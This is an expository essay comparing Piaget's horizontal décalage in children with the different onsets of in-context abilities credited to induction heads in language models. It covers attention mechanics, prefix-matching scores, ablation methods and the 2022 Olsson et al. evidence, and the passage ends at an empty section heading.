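# Why in-context abilities credited to induction heads appear at different times in training

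## Horizontal décalage in children and induction heads in language models

Horizontal décalage is the psychologist Jean Piaget's term for a delay between tasks that, according to his theory, need the same mental structure. A child solves one of them years before the other. Language models show similar delays. They can copy a passage from the prompt, label a new example after seeing a few labelled ones, translate words and complete patterns. An influential line of research credits all these abilities to one kind of component, the induction head, but they appear at different times in training.

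### Amount, weight and volume

Piaget's best-known cases are conservation tasks, which test whether a child understands that a quantity stays the same when an object changes shape. In the test for amount, the experimenter shows the child two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a sausage and asks whether both still have the same amount of clay. Young children often answer that the sausage has more, because it is longer. In the test for weight, the experimenter balances the two balls on a scale, reshapes one and asks whether they will still weigh the same. In the test for volume, the child has to predict whether the ball and the sausage will raise the water level equally when placed under water in two identical glasses.

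Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder put the conservation of amount at around seven or eight, according to Psychology Notes HQ's *Conservation in Psychology*. Weight usually follows at nine or ten, and volume at eleven or twelve. So an eight-year-old may say that a ball of clay rolled into a sausage still has the same amount of clay but is now lighter. These ages are averages and depend on the pass mark. The share of children who succeed rises over several years, so requiring half of an age group to pass gives a younger age than requiring three quarters.

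Horizontal décalage is a problem for Piaget because the right answer has the same justification each time: nobody added or removed any clay, and anyone could roll the sausage back into a ball. According to Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), Piaget held that a child's mental operations form well-integrated sets, or structured wholes. *The Years 2 Through 11*, a textbook account of his work, makes the stronger claim that no single operation makes sense apart from the others the child can perform. A child who has such a structure should therefore have it for amount of clay, weight and volume alike.

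Mounoud (1981), in *Cognitive Development*, recounts how Piaget ran into this difficulty and introduced the term horizontal décalage, which names the problem but doesn't solve it. Mounoud, who had worked with Piaget in Geneva, added that if a child reasons correctly in one situation and not in another, psychologists can no longer determine from a single test whether the child has the structure. For example, it is unclear whether an eight-year-old who passes on amount and fails on weight has it. Psychologists have given several answers, some of which reject the idea of a common structure altogether.

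Not every change of material produces a delay. Aleksandar Baucal, in a summary that the Jean Piaget Society published, describes giving preschool and first-grade children three conservation tasks, one about number, one about pearls and one about liquid. About 80% of the children performed alike on all three. That leaves a common structure as a live possibility for some groups of tasks, and it means that a delay, where one does turn up, needs an explanation of its own. (Piaget also spoke of vertical décalage, which Lancaster University's *Décalage*, a glossary entry, defines as the partial working of a structure at an earlier stage, before it has fully developed.)

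### How a language model predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs the model on a lot of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

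The measure of error is the loss. For a single prediction it is

$$L = -\ln p,$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat.

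To follow an ability through training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and run the same test on each. The spacing of the checkpoints limits what they can find out. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, saved 30 checkpoints over one billion training tokens, the first after 250,000. They could not use OLMo, an openly available family of models, because its earliest checkpoint comes after four billion tokens. By then the induction heads have probably formed, and researchers cannot recover the order of earlier changes.

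Inside the model, each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers that starts out encoding little more than the token at that position and where it stands. The model's layers then add information to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. From each vector a head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *t* with the key at every position *j* up to *t*, and the better the match, the more attention that position gets:

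$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the attention weights at each position add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights and adds the result (after a further multiplication) to the vector at position *t*. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head draws information from, and the values determine what information it adds.

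### An induction head at work

In the five-token text "lamp, river, nine, cloud, lamp", "river" is a likely next token only because it followed "lamp" the first time. A model can use this repetition to predict "river" with two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and adds information about which token is there to the current position's vector.

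| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none |
| 2 | river | preceded by "lamp" |
| 3 | nine | preceded by "river" |
| 4 | cloud | preceded by "nine" |
| 5 | lamp | preceded by "cloud" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, the current token is "lamp", so the head's query looks for a key marked "preceded by lamp". The key at position 2 has that mark, so most of the attention goes there. The value at position 2 encodes the token "river", and the head's output raises the score of "river" as the next token. If the next token is "river", the same steps at position 6 direct attention to position 3 and raise the score of "nine". An induction head can continue a repetition this way to its end once the repetition has begun.

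In the usual notation, "lamp" is A and "river" is B. When the text contains A B and then A again, the head makes B more likely to come next. The rule holds for any A and B, so unlike a stored table of common word pairs, it works even on tokens that never appeared next to each other in the training data.

The mechanism needs two heads because B and the second A initially have no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. An attention weight depends only on the two vectors it connects, and the vector at "river" contains no information about "lamp" until the first head adds it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) accordingly reports that two-layer models form induction heads but one-layer models do not.

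Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well this account fits the heads in a real model, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper. The Redwood team used small models made only of two attention layers. They replaced each head's attention with the idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the preceding token preserved 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule of exact matching preserved only about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row, so that A B C followed by A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. Even in a very small model, then, the induction head does somewhat more than the textbook rule, and the idealised version still missed a good part of what it does.

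### The prefix-matching score

Researchers usually cannot trace the weights of larger models by hand, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must make the attended token more probable (copying). Random tokens leave repetition as the only basis for prediction, whereas in normal prose a head might attend to a plausible next word for other reasons.

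The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of this definition. Take *N* random tokens and write them out twice. In the form that *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives, the score of a head is

$$PM = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{t,\,t-N+1}.$$

For a position *t* in the second copy, the same token appears at *t* − *N* in the first copy, so an induction head should attend to the next position, *t* − *N* + 1. If the sequence is "lamp, river, nine, cloud" written twice, *N* is 4, and the formula averages three attention weights: from position 5 to 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. If those are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A perfect induction head scores 1. With the more usual *N* of 50, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything up to the current position would score about 0.014.

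Research groups test for induction heads with different sequences. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of 1,000 common tokens, so a head has to match across a thousand positions to do well. Scores of 0.5 in two papers are therefore not quite equivalent, and a threshold for saying that a head "has formed" can be interpreted only alongside the test used.

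The score also describes a head rather than the model's output. In the run Aoyama and colleagues show, the model's accuracy at completing the repeated sequence rose slightly later than the scores of its heads. This small lag comes partly from the measure. Accuracy counts a prediction as correct only when the right token ranks first, so that token can climb from rank 50,257 to rank 2 without changing accuracy. When Aoyama and colleagues measured the right token's average rank instead, it changed at about the same time as the heads, which removed most of the lag between the mechanism and the behaviour that defines it.

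### Disabling a head and swapping its output

A head can have a high score even if the model does not rely on it for anything. Researchers test for reliance by ablation, which means disabling the head and seeing which behaviour gets worse. The simplest way is to replace the head's output with zeros, but later layers may never have received such an input in training, and that alone can make the model fail. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead use the head's average output over many prompts. This removes the head's information about the current prompt but keeps its typical output.

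A more selective method blocks a head's attention only to chosen positions. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* applies it to a system that feeds speech into a language model. The experiment blocks the top-scoring heads from attending to the speech positions and counts the extra errors in the transcript, then repeats this with random heads from the same layers. Some comparison of this kind is essential because disabling enough heads of any sort will damage a model.

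The details of an ablation can change which component gets the credit. For most of their ablations, Olsson and colleagues ran the model once to record where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output removed and all the attention weights fixed at their recorded values. Under this procedure, removing the previous-token head does not stop the induction head from attending to the right place, because the recorded weights already point there. The method therefore isolates what the induction head passes on and captures almost none of the previous-token head's role in making the match possible.

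Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "lamp river nine cloud lamp" and then on "lamp stone nine cloud lamp". The model tends to predict "river" after the first prompt and "stone" after the second. The researcher repeats the second run, but overwrites the induction head's output at the final position with its output from the first run. If the probability of "river" goes up, the head's output carried information about which word had followed "lamp".

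Yin and Steinhardt use a version of this to look for heads that encode which task a prompt demonstrates. They shuffle the answers in prompts of solved examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, then insert a head's average output from the intact prompts. The more this moves the model towards the right answer, the higher the head scores.

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component, and patching tests whether the component's output is enough to shift the behaviour. If two heads can do the same job, removing one may change nothing. Results from either method also apply only to the checkpoint tested, and a head that matters little at the end of training may have mattered a great deal when the ability first appeared.

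### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning means using information in the prompt to make better predictions, without changing the model's weights. Researchers measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One starts from the fact that models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones, because there is more text to draw on. Olsson and colleagues compare the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. By the 50th token the language and the kind of document are usually clear, and the 500th is close to the end of the 512-token texts they used. They describe the two positions as somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt call this quantity the token-loss difference and define it so that a larger number means more in-context learning (Olsson and colleagues subtract the other way round):

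$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

with both losses averaged over many texts. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The measure covers every kind of help that earlier text can give, including a character's recurring name. Olsson and colleagues chose it for this breadth, but they acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. In their experiments, disabling most heads other than induction heads seemed to *increase* in-context learning. They attribute this to tokens that are predictable both from general knowledge and from the earlier text. When the model loses some of its general knowledge, the earlier text helps more with these tokens, so the difference grows even though the model has become worse.

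The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right answer to a new example of a task after seeing several solved ones in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt test 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten solved examples per prompt. A model could improve a lot on the token-loss difference just by getting better at repeated names and phrases, without improving on tasks like these. A paper's date for the arrival of "in-context learning" may therefore refer to either ability.

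Few-shot tasks also differ in whether the answer appears in the prompt. In an extractive task, the model picks the answer out of the prompt. For example, if the task is to pick the animal from a list, then after "hammer, otter, cup: otter" the model should complete "fork, heron, brick:" with "heron". In an abstractive task, the model has to supply the answer from what it learned in training. Given "hot: cold" and "tall: short", it should complete "early:" with "late".

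Literal copying cannot solve the abstractive task, because "late" does not appear in the prompt. It also fails on the extractive task. The prompt ends with a colon, so an induction head that follows the simple rule will match the earlier colon, attend to the word after it and promote "otter", the answer to the previous question. To get to "heron", the head would have to match on something more abstract than the identity of a token, or other components would have to produce the answer. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads do match more abstractly in large enough models, completing patterns whose parts are only similar, such as a word and its translation.

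### One mechanism, several onsets

Piaget credited one mental structure with the conservation of amount, weight and volume in clay, but children acquire the three at different ages. Similarly, the shared-mechanism claim credits induction heads with literal copying and several other in-context abilities, but models acquire these at different points in training. The comparison covers only this pattern and does not require that a model reason like a child or that training resemble growing up.

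The underlying structure is easier to date in models than in children. Piaget had to infer it from the same tests whose timing was in question, which is how Mounoud's difficulty arose. With the prefix-matching score, researchers can date the formation of induction heads without relying on tests of translation or few-shot labelling. They can then measure the gap between the formation of the heads and the first appearance of an ability separately from the gap between one ability and the next. Induction heads cannot have produced an ability that appears before any of them has formed, but timing alone cannot show whether they produced one that appears later.

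Each date is an onset, the point in one training run at which a score or an ability first passes a stated threshold. Aoyama and colleagues found that the onset of induction heads depends on how much text the model processes at each update of its weights, and hardly at all on the model's size. By their formula, doubling the number of texts per update makes the onset about 1.5 times later when measured in training tokens, but about a fifth earlier when measured in updates. The order of onsets from different runs can therefore depend on whether one counts tokens or updates. Within a single run, both counts give the same order. The parallel with horizontal décalage is exact there, because researchers credit several abilities to one mechanism and those abilities have different onsets.

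## Three explanations for a delay between related abilities

Psychologists have defended three explanations of horizontal décalage, Piaget's term for a delay between abilities that seem to need the same cognitive structure. For example, a child may pass the conservation test for amount of clay but fail the one for weight. The child may already have the structure that both tests need but find the weight test too difficult. The weight test may instead need that structure plus something the child has yet to acquire. Or the two tests may never have had a structure in common, in which case the child learns two separate skills at two ages and the delay is no longer puzzling. For language models, the corresponding explanations are task demands, composition and mistaken attribution, respectively.

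### Task demands

A child who has an ability can still fail a test of it by misunderstanding the question, losing track of parts of the problem or giving in to a tempting wrong answer. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence (what someone can do in principle) from performance (what they manage on a given test).

Gelman and Baillargeon describe a case in which little changed except the size of the task. In a 1980 study, Koslowski asked children to arrange ten sticks by length. Judged by this test, many of them could not put things in order. Yet 75% of those same children could arrange four sticks, and 81% could correctly insert two new sticks into a row of four. Children can use the same rule to arrange ten sticks as four, but they have to apply it more times.

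From 1970, the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone tried to quantify such demands. In his theory, the number of units of information a child can attend to at once rises with age, from three at seven or eight to four at nine or ten. (A chapter of his later book with Janice Johnson, *Mental Attention, Intelligence, and Consciousness*, describes mental attention as increasing the activation of the schemes, or units of knowledge, that matter for the task.) A child limited to three units can't yet do a task that needs four, even if its logic is the same as that of a task that needs three. According to *Concrete Operations and Attentional Capacity* (Chapman and Lindenberger, 1989), Pascual-Leone explained the gap between conserving amount and conserving weight this way.

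Chapman and Lindenberger tested whether capacity could also explain a delay in transitive reasoning. A child sees that stick A is longer than B and that B is longer than C, and must then work out how A compares with C. By their count, this takes three units of capacity, one for each relation, and the same task with weight should also take three. They gave both tasks to 120 West Berlin schoolchildren and estimated each child's capacity with two other tests, including repeating digits backwards. They found the delay, since 23 children passed on length and failed on weight, while only two did the reverse. But some children with a capacity of just three units passed on weight, so a need for a fourth unit could not explain the delay.

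They attribute the delay to young children judging weight by size. In the weight task, the lightest ball was also the largest, so size was misleading. In an earlier study, they found that the delay disappeared when all the objects were the same size. Having to ignore a misleading cue also makes a task more demanding, but it doesn't require more capacity.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this argument to language models. They tested how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, either by measuring the probability it gives that word or by prompting it to say which word is most likely to come next. They also gave models puzzles about patterns of digits, and either compared the probabilities of fixed answer options or had the model write out the answer. On ten training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a model with seven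 billion weights, both abilities appeared earlier in the less demanding tests, which used probabilities. Across 13 models of different sizes, the gap between the tests also tended to be smaller in larger models, although it stayed roughly flat in one family, Pythia.

The digit puzzles are cleaner evidence than prompts that ask for the next word, because both puzzle scores come from the same probabilities. The model can therefore rank the right answer above the alternatives before it would write that answer unaided. A prompt that asks for the next word also requires the model to interpret a question, and it may need other components for that. Some of what Hu and Frank call task demands may therefore be composition.

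If task demands explain a delay, the induction heads that the later ability depends on have already formed, but something about the task makes them fail more often. The relevant token may be further back, several earlier matches may compete, or the task may require many correct steps in a row. Reducing the demand responsible, without changing the task's rule, should make the ability appear earlier.

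### Composition

In Piaget's research, children could order objects by length about three years before they could order them by weight. In *Experiments in Seriation with Children*, Baylor and Lemoyne (1975) examined whether the way children get the information explains this delay. A child can see seven sticks at once, but can compare the weights of seven identical-looking cubes only two at a time. So they added a length task in which the child could look at only two sticks at a time. Like the weight task, this version was much harder than the ordinary length task. On this account, ordering by weight requires everything that ordering by length does, plus a way to combine separate comparisons into a single order.

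One could equally say that the pairwise comparisons place a heavier demand on one ability. Researchers can rarely tell from children's behaviour alone which description is better, but in a network they can look for the extra part, find out when it formed and disable it. An induction head is a composition in this sense, since it needs a previous-token head to work.

Composition makes one firm prediction about order, which is that no ability can appear before all its parts have. Piaget's early account of number failed this test. He held that children build the concept of number out of classification and ordering. In class inclusion, his standard test of classification, a child sees six roses and four tulips, for example, and is asked whether there are more roses or more flowers. According to Gelman and Baillargeon, most children conserve number by six or seven but do not understand class inclusion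 until nine or ten, and Piaget later dropped the account.

Abilities appearing in the expected order is weaker evidence that one builds on another. *A Longitudinal Study of Developmental Synchrony between Conceptual Identity, Seriation, and Transitivity* (1975) reports simplified tests given to 102 preschoolers twice, six months apart. For colour, number and length, identity came before ordering, and ordering before transitive reasoning. Transitive reasoning may well build on ordering, but the same sequence would appear if the transitive reasoning test were just harder than the ordering test.

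The composition explanation predicts that a language model forms another component, besides the induction heads, at about the time the later ability appears. Disabling that component should damage the later ability but leave literal copying intact, while disabling the induction heads should damage both.

### Mistaken attribution

Gelman and Baillargeon report that many studies have compared children's performance across Piaget's tasks, and that most found only weak correlations. They conclude that children develop concepts separately in each domain, without the integrating structures that a general stage theory needs. They also point out that Piaget never claimed all the abilities of a stage emerge together, so weak correlations alone do not refute him.

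Osherson (1974), whose work Gelman and Baillargeon discuss, used a formal version of Piaget's logic to design matching problems about lengths and about classes. Children solved about as many of one kind as of the other, but their patterns of errors differed, so they seem to have solved the two kinds in different ways. Gelman and Baillargeon also cite a study that followed children over time. In that study, 13 children passed a class-inclusion test before they conserved amount, 12 passed it afterwards and 13 passed both at about the same time. This variation in order makes it hard to see either ability as a part of the other.

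A child can also pass a test without using the mechanism it is meant to measure. Almost all the children in Chapman and Lindenberger's study passed class inclusion, including the first graders, whose average age was about seven. The researchers showed them ten round and three square pieces of red plastic, asked whether there were more red ones or more round ones, and accepted "because they're all red" as a good explanation. But a child can get from "all are red" to "more are red" without thinking about how the round and square pieces make up the whole. In a pilot study, this answer took two units of capacity, while an answer that mentioned both the whole and a part took three.

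Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, wrote that uneven development seems to be the rule and that many researchers had abandoned the strong version of stages. They still saw evidence for weaker versions in rapid change across many domains at certain ages and in regular sequences within a domain, such as amount, then weight, then volume.

If the later ability has been mistakenly attributed to induction heads, it should survive their removal and depend on other components of the network. The clearest evidence would be a training run in which the ability appears before any induction head has formed.

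### Same heads, same circuit or same algorithm

All three explanations depend on whether two tasks use "the same mechanism", which can mean at least three things. The tasks may use the same heads, the same circuit (the same components connected in the same way), or the same algorithm (the same sequence of steps, whichever heads carry it out).

The best-known case of reuse involves indirect-object identification (IOI) and the Colored Objects task. In IOI, the model reads a sentence such as "When Ada and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Ada". In Colored Objects, it reads a list of coloured things and has to name the colour of one of them. Merullo and colleagues (2023) found in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads and used largely the same process. This is good evidence that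 the tasks share heads and fairly good evidence that they share an algorithm.

The same heads can also behave differently depending on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models prompts stating which of three links, A to B, B to C and A to C, were present. One instruction asked whether there was a path from A through B to C, and the other asked about the direct link from A to C. They then slightly changed the output of one head and measured how later heads responded. In one small model, with the same weights and the same facts in the prompt, one head's effect on a second went from −0.0145 under the path instruction to 0.001 under the direct-link instruction, while its effect on a third more than doubled.

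Researchers edited the internal state of two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, to switch which fact each model read, without changing the written instruction. The same heads then responded to a different fact. The edit also changed how an earlier head affected a later one. Compared with using an average of the two conditions, knowing whether the edit was in place reduced the error in predicting the later head's response by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. So two tasks can use the same heads with different working connections, though how much the connections change depends on the model.

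*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit through training and finds that heads join and leave it while the overall algorithm stays the same. A researcher who compared only the lists of heads at two checkpoints could therefore wrongly conclude that the mechanism had changed.

Lists of heads therefore need some interpretation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that two ways of prompting for the same task share, on average, 73% of the heads that represent it. When a head reappears across tasks, it often produces different outputs. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different tasks found different sets of heads, but the sets shared a general component that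 worked across tasks. The paper's discussion adds that a model could show this tendency everywhere and still produce it with largely separate sets of heads.

Two tasks may also share heads because their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison of two yes-or-no tasks. The shared heads might combine the evidence, or they might only help produce the "yes" or "no". Its review of earlier work on reuse concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

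The shared-mechanism claim could therefore be right that the same induction heads support different abilities, but wrong that they use the same algorithm for each. For example, a head that copies "river" after "lamp" because "river" followed an earlier "lamp" might help with translation by matching words on meaning instead. The model might learn to match on meaning later than it learns to match identical words.

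### When ablation misleads

Ablation can miss a head's contribution because other heads may take over. Wang and colleagues (2022) found this in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that first described the IOI circuit. When they disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had previously contributed little contributed more, and the model kept most of its preference for the right name. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation even in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards having backups.

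Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head adds 3 points to the correct token's score and a backup head adds 0.5. When a researcher disables the first head, the backup's contribution rises to 3. The total falls only from 3.5 to 3, so the first head appears to contribute 0.5 points instead of 3. The researcher might then reject the shared-mechanism claim even though the first head supplied 3 of the 3.5 points in the intact model.

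Disabling both heads together would expose the error. The procedure used by Olsson and colleagues might too, because it kept every head's attention fixed at its original values, which prevents a backup head from attending somewhere new. If the backup forms late in training, disabling the first head will do a lot of damage at an early checkpoint and little at the end, even though the first head has not changed.

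Ablation can also implicate components that are not specific to the ability. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for the circuits behind six tasks in five models, then disabled each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. With one search method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did on average. With a second method the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of components other than attention heads, and many of those served every task.

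Their results also show that the components identified depend heavily on the search method. The circuits that the two methods found for a given task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits found for two different tasks with the first method alone overlapped by 56%. Li and Subramani also disabled random components of the same number and kind to control for general damage. For claims about induction heads, it is also useful to test whether disabling them hurts the ability in question more than it hurts unrelated abilities.

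### How measurement changes the date

**Illustration.** Suppose that one step of a mechanism, such as copying a single token, succeeds with probability

$$r = \frac{t}{t+T}$$

after *t* tokens of training, where *T* is the amount of training at which the step works half the time. A one-step task reaches 50% accuracy at *t* = *T*. A task that needs five correct steps succeeds with probability $r^5$ if the steps are independent. At *t* = *T* that is only about 3%. The task reaches 50% when *r* is about 0.87, which happens at about 6.7*T*. Both tasks use the same mechanism and nothing else, yet one appears almost seven times later than the other.

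For *n* steps and a pass mark *c*, the onset is

$$t = \frac{T}{c^{-1/n}-1}.$$

The choice of pass mark changes both dates and the ratio between them:

| Pass mark | One-step task | Five-step task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11*T* | 1.7*T* | 15 |
| 50% | *T* | 6.7*T* | 6.7 |
| 90% | 9*T* | 47*T* | 5.2 |

Changing the metric can remove the delay. If the researcher gives credit for each correct step instead of requiring all five, the average score on the longer task is *r*, and it reaches 50% at *T*, like the score on the one-step task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On arithmetic problems, the share of completely correct answers jumped at a certain model size, while a score that gave partial credit for correct digits improved smoothly.

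Scoring doesn't explain every sudden onset, however. A smoother score can reveal progress a model was already making, but on some tasks there is no early progress. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures.

The spacing of checkpoints can distort the measured delay. If *T* is one billion tokens, the two tasks in the illustration reach 50% accuracy at 1 billion and 6.7 billion tokens, a delay of 5.7 billion. With a checkpoint every four billion tokens, a researcher would first see them pass 50% at 4 billion and 8 billion, and would measure a delay of 4 billion. With one every ten billion, both would pass by the first checkpoint and seem to appear at the same time. A small test set also makes the dates less certain.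 With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, and accuracy on the five-step task rises from 45% to 55% between about 5.8 and 7.9 billion tokens.

With composition, by contrast, a task that needs two parts becomes possible when the later one forms, at least in the simplest case, where each part either works or doesn't. Gradual learning gives much the same result. Suppose one part succeeds half the time at *T*, the other at 20*T*, and the task needs one correct step from each. The task then reaches 50% success at about 21.9*T*. If the faster part develops twice as quickly, this only moves to about 21.0*T*, but if the slower part does, it moves to about 11.8*T*.

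Speeding up the common mechanism would therefore help to tell the two explanations apart. In the five-step task, where one mechanism performs every step, halving *T* halves both onset times. When the task also needs a slower part, halving *T* hardly affects the later onset. Accuracy at a single checkpoint provides a rougher test. If one step works 80% of the time, five independent steps should all succeed about 33% of the time. Accuracy far below that would suggest the task needs something else, or that errors become more likely in later steps.

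### Observations that favour each explanation

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a model may need another component to translate, and may still fail on long prompts after it develops that component. In the table, the earlier ability is literal copying, and the proposed shared mechanism is induction heads.

| Test | Task demands | Composition | Mistaken attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
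| Make the later task lighter but keep its rule | It appears closer to copying | It still waits for the further part | Its date has no particular link to copying |
| Disable the induction heads and any backups | Both abilities suffer | Both abilities suffer | Only copying suffers |
| Look for other components that only the later ability needs | None forms at its onset | One forms at about its onset | Other components are enough on their own |
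| Make the induction heads form earlier | Both abilities appear earlier | The later ability hardly moves if the further part is slower | The later ability does not move |

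## The 2022 claim that the same heads copy, translate and complete patterns

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic claimed that the same heads copy, translate and complete patterns. They argued that induction heads, although defined only by literal copying, might be responsible for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They also reported that the heads form during a short period early in training. Whether their evidence also dates translation and pattern completion to that period depends on what they measured and at which checkpoints.

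### Six lines of evidence

The team studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations. The small models have one to six layers. Some contain only attention layers, while others also have MLP layers, which process the vector at each position without moving information between positions. The large models all have MLP layers and range from 13 million to 13 billion weights. The argument's six premises cover different models.

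| Premise | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning sharply improves | Correlational | All sizes |
| A design change that makes induction heads easier to form brings the improvement forward | Causal, since the team changed the design and watched the result | One and two layers |
| Disabling induction heads removes much of the in-context learning | Causal | Small models only |
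| Some induction heads also translate and match abstract patterns | Selected examples, with no ablation | One model with 13 billion weights |
| The known workings of induction heads could extend to abstract patterns | Reasoning from the weights | Small attention-only models |
| Small and large models look alike on all the measures, so they probably work alike | Analogy | From small to large |

Olsson and colleagues rate their overall evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones. This weakens the claim about translation, because their examples of it come from the largest model. They had no ablations for the large models, partly because a larger model has more heads to disable and each test takes more computation. By their estimate, a full set of ablations on a model with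 1,000 times as many weights needs about 10,000 times as much computation.

### The bump in the loss curve

The token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats early in training, then rises quickly to about 0.4 and stays there. Olsson and colleagues put this rise at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although they give 1 to 3 billion for the small models. In the same window, some heads' prefix-matching scores rise sharply. The training loss, which otherwise falls more and more slowly, briefly falls faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, show none of these changes.

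To see what the models had learned, the team compared their predictions on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book before and after the window. The models got better at completing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". A mechanism that copies whatever followed a word last time would make this mistake. This is only one paragraph, but it suggests that the models learned largely literal copying in the window.

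The small models show much more clearly than the large ones how closely the changes coincide. The team saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, about one every 50 million tokens. For the large models they had only 14 or 15, each taken after at least twice as much training as the one before, except at the very end. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore contains perhaps one checkpoint of a large model, so two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

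Even if induction heads formed at exactly the same time as in-context learning improved, that would not show that they caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn during this window to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads would be one result, and other mechanisms that formed at the same time might account for much of the in-context learning.

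### Building the previous token into the keys

An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues removed this dependence with a design they call smeared keys. Each head's key at position *j* becomes a mixture of the ordinary key there and the one before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The number *s* lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value in training. In "lamp, river, nine, cloud, lamp", the key at "river" now contains part of the key for "lamp", so a single head can match the second "lamp" to "river" without using another layer.

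With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the change, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The point at which induction heads formed shifted together with the improvement in the token-loss difference. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) value this experiment because it interferes with how the mechanism forms, unlike disabling a head in a finished model.

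The one-layer result also counts against the rival explanation. A one-layer model can't combine heads across layers, but it still improved once smeared keys let it form induction heads. However, other combinations of heads could still contribute in larger models, and the team tried smeared keys only in models with one or two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, which means other mechanisms may also contribute.

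### Disabling the heads in small models

In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. This result is easy to interpret because, with the attention weights fixed, the heads' contributions to the output are nearly additive, so removing one head roughly measures how much it contributes.

MLP layers make it harder to measure each head's contribution, because they can combine the outputs of several heads so that the total effect is no longer the sum of the separate effects. In one six-layer model with MLPs, disabling one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from disabling the others, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why. They regard the results of disabling heads in models with MLPs as only suggestive.

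All these experiments measured the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed few-shot accuracy mostly to function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples show.

### Three heads in a model with 13 billion weights

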